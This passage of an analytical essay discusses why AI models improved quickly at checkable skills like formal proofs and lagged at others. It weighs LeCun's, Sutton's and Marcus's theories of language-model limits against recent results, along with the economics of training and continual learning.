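Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Under LeCun's formula for compounding errors, if each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and nothing checked it, a proof of that length would be free of errors about once in 24 million tries. But the checker rejects a faulty step wherever it occurs, and the author, human or machine, can then repair it, so length alone doesn't prevent a proof from being correct.

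The check was also quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files in the proof. One independent checking program checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

A valid proof could still prove the wrong statement. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out. They extracted the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already written in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical. Several checkers in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof, a standard of verification that hardly any other human activity has.

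The check explains how such a long argument could be free of mistakes, but not where the ideas came from. Tao had said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams writes that the proof is still too long and too rough for mathematicians to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Verifiability made the training possible, but that training could also have produced models that wrote flawless routine proofs and never solved a famous problem.

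### Games, robots and other hard cases

Unfamiliar games are a useful test because nobody could supply experts' solutions to the private ones, yet the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from almost zero to over 80% within eight months. Either practice on similar games was enough, or skills from other training carried over. Either explanation is evidence against the idea that every new ability needs its own experts, although games do have the other four properties.

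Robot scores are harder to explain, because robot handling looks much less trainable. Playground's explanation for their sudden rise in autumn 2026 is that AI companies began training their language models specifically to control robots. That would account for the rise without implying that the five properties matter little. These models control a robot by writing code, so they should get better at it as their coding improves. Across 21 models, the rankings on coding and robot tests match closely, with a correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher on Playground's robot index than its coding would predict, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 190 points higher. On the index's scale, those differences multiply a model's odds of beating a rival by about nine and three, respectively.

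Google's models did not show the same jump. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, average coding performance rose from the 64th percentile to the 84th, but the robot rating rose only 70 points. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, coding rose less, from the 79th percentile to the 86th, but the robot rating rose 317 points. Something other than coding must have improved in OpenAI's model. Playground found that general intelligence scores did not account for the jump either, but says its public results cannot identify the cause. Better vision is another possible cause. If the companies did train for robots, they could have used simulators, which provide free restarts and automatic checks, and the case would then support the explanation.

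Freelance projects are a more serious difficulty because their quality is a matter of judgement, yet the best agents became far better at them in little more than a year. Part of the reason may be that a second model can mark the work using experts' rubrics. Such marking is unreliable, and the Center for AI Safety found that its automatic judge passed far too many projects. But a flawed check can apparently still produce a lot of progress, so checks don't have to be "cheap and correct" for models to improve.

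The opposite exception is a skill that looks easy to train but remains poor. Counting patches of grassland in a picture has a definite answer, is easy to repeat and requires no memory of earlier pictures. Yet in July 2026 the best model still got only about 11% of such visual questions right. The five properties describe skills that developers can train, but developers have not trained all of them.

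### Other explanations

An alternative explanation is that models are good at whatever AI companies have paid to improve. Andrej Karpathy made this case in a 2026 talk, according to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. For example, he attributed the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to what the developer had chosen to include in the training data, and he said users are at the mercy of such choices. This accounts well for the failures at counting, since few customers pay for it, and it would explain the robot scores if Playground is right.

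But money cannot be the whole explanation. Companies have paid billions of dollars for expert work, much of it on office skills, yet no model in Epoch AI's November test met the standard for an employee. Developers have also collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations, by Patel's estimate, without producing a robot that can do complex, open-ended jobs. Spending also depends partly on the five properties, because companies have good reason to spend where training works.

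An older explanation comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers match adults at intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual reason given for this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to people even though they are very complicated. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and may seem difficult mainly because people are not very good at it.

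Moravec's paradox correctly predicts that AI would become good at mathematics before robot handling, and that a model might prove theorems but fail to count fields. It explains the timing less well. Language models were poor at mathematics for years before they became good at it, while the evolutionary history that the paradox relies on stayed the same. The paradox also doesn't explain some of the failures at office work. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported blank answers as a finding when it should have suspected its own experiment, and designing experiments is not an ancient skill. The paradox does help to explain one column of the table, because people seldom write down how they do things that take no conscious thought.

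There may also be nothing special to explain. All these abilities may be improving, with some further behind, and today's differences may last only a year or two. The rapid gains in robot control and freelance work fit this view, as does the recent progress in learning from experience on Epoch AI's board game.

Such a lag is compatible with the training explanation. Karpathy expects AI to automate nearly everything eventually, and thinks verifiability mainly determines the order. Lag alone does not explain why mathematics should come first and learning on the job last, whereas the training method does. The two views differ on what will happen to skills that nobody can check well. If models get better at them as fast as they did at mathematics, checking mattered less than it now appears. If progress comes mainly where someone has built a new simulator or a better way of marking, the training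 explanation will be much stronger. The results from autumn 2026 cannot settle this, because outsiders do not know what the companies trained their models on.

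## Are the remaining limits built into language models?

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus all expected language models to run into limits, but they disagree about the cause. LeCun blames the material that models learn from, Sutton the lack of a goal, and Marcus the lack of explicit rules. If any of them is right about the cause, more training of the usual kind will not remove the remaining limits. Their predictions could have come true for other reasons, though, so a better test of each theory is to check its implications beyond the limit it was meant to explain.

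### LeCun: text cannot teach physics

In an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine with a good world model can compare several actions before taking any of them.

LeCun thinks that predicting text cannot produce such a model, and that predicting video in the same way would not work either. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network that predicts the frame directly tends to produce averages. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1), and training penalizes the square of the error. For a guess *g*, the average penalty is:

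½*g*² + ½(1 − *g*)²

This is lowest when *g* is ½, so the network predicts grey, although the pixel will never be grey. Across a whole frame, these predictions produce a blur. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts each frame into a more abstract description and predicts the next description, leaving out details that nobody could predict. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives the example of a dropped bottle, which will certainly fall and may splash, though no one can say where each droplet will go.

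LeCun has also changed his comparison with children. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old had taken in about fifty times as many bytes as a language model. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he said the child had taken in about as much data as all the text on the internet, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. Since the amounts are similar, the argument now depends on what kind of data a learner gets.

The theory implies that language models should be bad at anything involving cameras and sensors. In Paris, LeCun called them "completely useless, essentially" for such signals, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He was nearly right about controlling robots at the time, but within months general language models had overtaken the specialized robot policies.

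LeCun could reasonably defend his claim about text by answering that these models also train on images, and perhaps in robot simulators, so they show nothing about text alone. But if developers can fix the problem by training an ordinary language model on images and in simulators as well, the limit came from the data rather than the model.

His own alternative has had some success. One example is V-JEPA 2, a video model. According to Meta's summary, which Language Log reproduces, it was trained further on less than 62 hours of robot video and could then pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories, without any data from either one. That is very little robot data, but picking and placing is one of the easier jobs for an arm. The result shows that the approach works, but not that it works better than a language model would.

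LeCun's other evidence is that no one has built a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself everywhere. His theory would explain this, but so would Brooks's argument about touch, the shortage of recorded movement, and Patel's view that models learn too slowly from what they see. The strongest support for LeCun is probably the vision exam from July, in which leading models could not count patches of grassland. Those models received the pictures as tokens, and LeCun says turning images into tokens loses much of what matters about the physical world.

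### Sutton: imitation leaves nothing to learn from

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton made an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Without a goal, no action is better than any other.
2. Predicting the next token is not a goal in this sense, because the prediction does not change the world.
3. A model without a goal has no way of telling, in ordinary use, whether it said the right thing.
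4. It therefore can't learn from experience. Nor does imitation give it useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be a first guess about something the learner can check.

Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then give it goals through reinforcement learning. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle. But he said that in practice, researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it, and that methods that learn from experience alone eventually overtake theirs.

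Patel was describing reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has worked far better than Sutton's argument would suggest. It also depends on imitation, because pretraining makes a model's first successes possible. Reflecting on the interview later, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were still useful for getting civilization going.

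Sutton treats mathematics as a special case because its rules are known. A program can work out exactly where each step of a proof leads, but it has to learn the consequences of actions in the world. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he went further, saying the field had no examples of a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he half expected someone to find a counterexample. EfficientZero V2, which plays Atari games by trying out moves in a model it has learned, looks like a counterexample. Sutton's co-founder, Khurram Javed, immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions.

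Sutton's theory that imitation leaves a system unable to learn from consequences at all now looks wrong. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, yet the best language models learn them in fewer actions than people do. Sutton can still say that the models have learned nothing lasting, because this learning happens in the context window.

Another part of Sutton's theory has held up better. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. It implies that a model will struggle with the peculiarities of a particular workplace even after enormous amounts of training, which is what Epoch AI found when it gave models its own staff's work. For the same reason, Sutton calls using synthetic training data "a big mistake". His interviewer objected that some newer self-driving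 companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators and keep correcting them, so every new skill has to wait for people to do that work.

Sutton thinks neural networks are capable of lasting learning but use the wrong algorithm. He thinks catastrophic forgetting could be cured by giving each weight its own step size, which sets how far training moves that weight. In the two-weight program that learned how many signatures an order needs, training on domestic orders lowered *a* from 1 to 0, so the estimate for foreign orders, *a* + *b*, fell from 2 to 1. A smaller step size for *a* would have slowed that fall.

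If *b* moves nine times as far as *a* at each step, training on foreign orders gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1.8. Training on domestic orders then lowers *a* to 0, and the estimate for foreign orders falls only to 1.8. The difficulty is that the algorithm has to learn which weights should move slowly while it is training them. Sutton would combine this method with randomly resetting units, which he and Dohare tested. Javed says that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods. If they are right, the limit is built into today's models but not into neural networks in general.

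### Marcus: networks need symbols

Symbolic AI works with explicit symbols and rules, such as equations, logical statements or instructions of the form "if this, then that". A calculator follows exact rules, so it never gets a sum slightly wrong, whereas a neural network produces whatever its training has made likely. Marcus has argued for decades that reliable AI needs both symbolic methods and neural networks, a combination known as neurosymbolic AI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls this combination the most promising route to systems that reason robustly, and argues against relying on scale alone.

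In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus now says the industry has taken his advice, and points to leaked source code from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The code centred on a 3,167-line program with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He says McCarthy and Minsky, two founders of symbolic AI, would have recognized it at once. He also counts code interpreters, tools and harnesses as examples, and says he called for exactly this kind of supplement in 2018 and 2022.

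Marcus's opponents reply that this makes the claim too easy to satisfy. Almost all software contains conditional rules, even the software that runs a website, so finding them around a language model proves little. They also remember Marcus saying that language models were the wrong approach, which is a much stronger claim than saying they would benefit from a code interpreter.

Whether a tool supports Marcus should depend on what it does. A code interpreter does part of the model's reasoning when the model hands it a calculation, while a harness that passes commands between a model and a computer does none. A proof checker might only confirm a finished proof, or it might reject bad steps while the model is still looking for one. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent by George Tsoukalas and colleagues that used a proof checker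 in the second way. A language model proposed strategies, and the checker, Lean, verified each step. The agent solved nine open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Results obtained without a checker help show how much the checker matters. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture in discrete geometry by reasoning at length in text. Mathematicians found the counterexample in the transcript and rewrote it as a shorter proof. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thought the main news was that the model had managed without the elaborate scaffolding of earlier systems. Newport was sceptical about how far this success would carry over to other fields. Still, the disproof is strong evidence that a language model can make a mathematical discovery without a symbolic engine.

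Very long proofs support Marcus's view better. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. Lean is designed to reject such filler. Four months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) credits Alpöge's guidance, Lean, and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that many people spent years building. He doubts that the method would help much in biology, business or robotics.

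Months of expert guidance do seem to have mattered for that proof, but other results needed less. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Lean's role in those results is unclear. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not said whether its model wrote each proof in one go and had it checked afterwards, or used Lean repeatedly while writing it.

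Symbolic methods can also use very little computing power. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, for about $0.000035 a puzzle. Combined with a neural system, it scored 31.5% on a contest leaderboard, more than either could alone. Frontier language models now do much better, but at far greater cost. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a robot study in which a hybrid system used nearly a hundred times less energy than the neural system it was compared with, but he admits that the hybrid's designers had built it for that particular job. These results are evidence that symbolic methods save computing power, but they don't show that neural networks need them.

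Adding symbolic tools has so far not made language models reliable, although Marcus's theory implies that it should. In the ExpertCrowd software test, models that could write and run code still rarely solved a task on every attempt. Marcus accepts that symbolic tools are only a starting point and that trustworthy AI also needs better knowledge, reasoning and world models. If he is right, a lack of symbols doesn't fully explain unreliability. Where tools do help, developers can attach them to an ordinary language model, so they can work around the weakness.

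The three critics cannot all be right about how to overcome these limits. Sutton told Patel that general methods such as search and learning had "totally won" against symbolic ones. He thinks language models already rely too much on human knowledge, while Marcus wants to build more in. All three agree that language models have limits, but they are not all supporting the same theory.

### The case for carrying on

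Defenders of the present approach can accept much of this criticism and still think the limits matter little. Patel, himself a critic, gives their best argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. If a person had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, no one would pay for the training. A model can learn this inefficiently and still be an excellent investment, because one training run serves billions of sessions.

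If a skill costs *F* to train, *n* sessions use it and each session costs *c* to run, the cost per session is:

*F*/*n* + *c*

Suppose training a skill costs $100 million. Over a billion sessions, that adds ten cents per session. If only one company needs the skill and uses it 10,000 times, the training adds $10,000 to each use. The argument is very strong for common tasks such as building a spreadsheet, which developers can work through one at a time. It fails for anything that only a few people need, unless skills trained on common tasks carry over to it.

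Developers are betting that more training and longer context windows will overcome the remaining limits. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the plan as training a model on millions of checkable tasks until it becomes a general problem solver that can learn whatever else it needs within a session. If context windows then grow long enough to hold an employee's first six months of work experience, the model's weights might never need to change.

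Memory is an obstacle to that plan. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context window. An employee who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for eight hours a day takes in about two million words, or 2.7 million tokens, in 125 working days. Holding those tokens, without any images, would take about 850 gigabytes, six times as much as the model's weights. Newer designs need less memory per token, so this may be only an engineering problem.

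The companies plan to address the remaining problems by automating AI research and having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Systems that learn inefficiently could still discover how to make learning efficient, because a researcher doesn't need to have an ability to find out how to build it. Research on sample efficiency also suits current models fairly well, since an agent can train a small network on a fixed amount of text and measure the result automatically. Current models are less suited to judging whether an experiment makes sense, as GPT-6 Astra's flawed pilot study for Epoch AI showed.

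Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks this discussion points researchers in the wrong direction. In his 2025 essay *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argued that continual learning does not matter for the current path of AI progress. He expects it to be solved eventually, but thinks it will lead to a new type of AI instead of improving the present one. He calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a problem so interesting that it distracts clever people from their work. In a 2026 reply to Patel's essay on data, he compared the preoccupation with sample efficiency to a career spent fixing weaknesses instead of building on strengths. He wrote that efficient learning is possible, since the brain does it, but that matching the brain might take $100 trillion of research, whereas existing methods are certain to change a great deal.

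Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling what works. He thought the differences between models and people were worth studying because they show what is still missing, and because models with both human-like learning and the advantages of software would be far more powerful than today's. He and Lambert disagree mainly about where to put money and attention. Lambert's argument is a good one for a company choosing its next project, but it does not show that the limits will go away.

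### Work that nobody can rehearse

Much of what people do at work is hard to train for in advance. Training needs tasks that can be restarted freely and checked automatically, which Patel calls "grindable". When an agent is learning to use a computer, for example, it is easy to check whether it ordered the right item from Amazon, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites instead, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build good ones itself.

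No one can build a realistic simulation of an election campaign, a court case or a new company. The results may take years, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed. A system has to learn such work from a small amount of real experience, so slow learning becomes a serious handicap. Patel mentions a remark by Dario Amodei that models may get worse with longer contexts than they were trained on. If skills don't carry over even to longer contexts, Patel argues, they may not carry over from office exercises to running a business. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and the private ARC-AGI-3 games show that models can handle some kinds of novelty very well.

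Some jobs involve more unusual work than others. Patel points out that software had already replaced many travel agents and bank tellers before modern AI, because their work was predictable. He thinks software engineering is less predictable than people assume, and in June 2026 he said he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would rise by 2028.

He could win that bet and still be wrong about rare tasks. He expects demand to rise largely because AI makes engineers more productive, and cheaper software could lead companies to order much more of it even if agents handled most of the unusual problems. A loss would also be hard to interpret, since a recession would reduce hiring too. A more informative test would be to look at what engineers spent their time on in 2028, and whether agents had learned to do the parts of the job that depend on knowing one company's systems.

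### Telling a fundamental limit from an engineering problem

Here, a limit is fundamental if it remains as long as developers build models in the current way, by pretraining on prediction, adding reinforcement learning and then freezing the weights. It is an engineering problem if more data, better simulators, longer contexts or new tools can remove it. A failure alone rarely shows which kind of limit caused it, because a missing simulator and a missing kind of learning can produce the same poor result. The best test would be to give a rival method the same data and computing power and see whether it succeeds where a language model fails.

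| Limit | Finding that would suggest it is fundamental | Finding that would suggest it is engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Need for data | Improved training keeps leaving language models thousands of times behind people, while a different kind of learner does well on a child's share of text. | An ordinary network with a better training recipe learns reliably in context after 200 million words. |
| Learning from work | Training on one user's sessions keeps damaging other abilities at every size, while a network with Sutton's algorithm keeps them. | An ordinary model absorbs months of one company's work into its weights and forgets nothing important. |
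| Physical skill | Language models stop improving on real robots, while a JEPA model with the same data carries on. | More simulation and recordings bring language models to human success rates. |
| Unusual work | Scores rise wherever developers have a simulator and stay flat elsewhere. | Training on simulated tasks also improves work that nobody trained for. |
| Reliability | Models keep breaking exact rules unless an outside program does that step. | Repeated attempts agree, with or without tools. |

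Patel leans towards seeing the limit in the second row as an engineering problem. He describes how, by the end of 2027, an agent might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up, and then move what it learned into its weights, perhaps through a form of the context distillation that Lampinen discusses. This would need no automatic check, only the thumbs up, and would give the model a training signal at every token.

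Sutton and Javed hope to have a much better method for continual learning within a couple of years, and LeCun's company has reportedly raised $1 billion, so there should eventually be rival systems to compare with language models. Performance on unusual work will be the hardest to test, because once researchers turn a job into a benchmark, developers can train for it.
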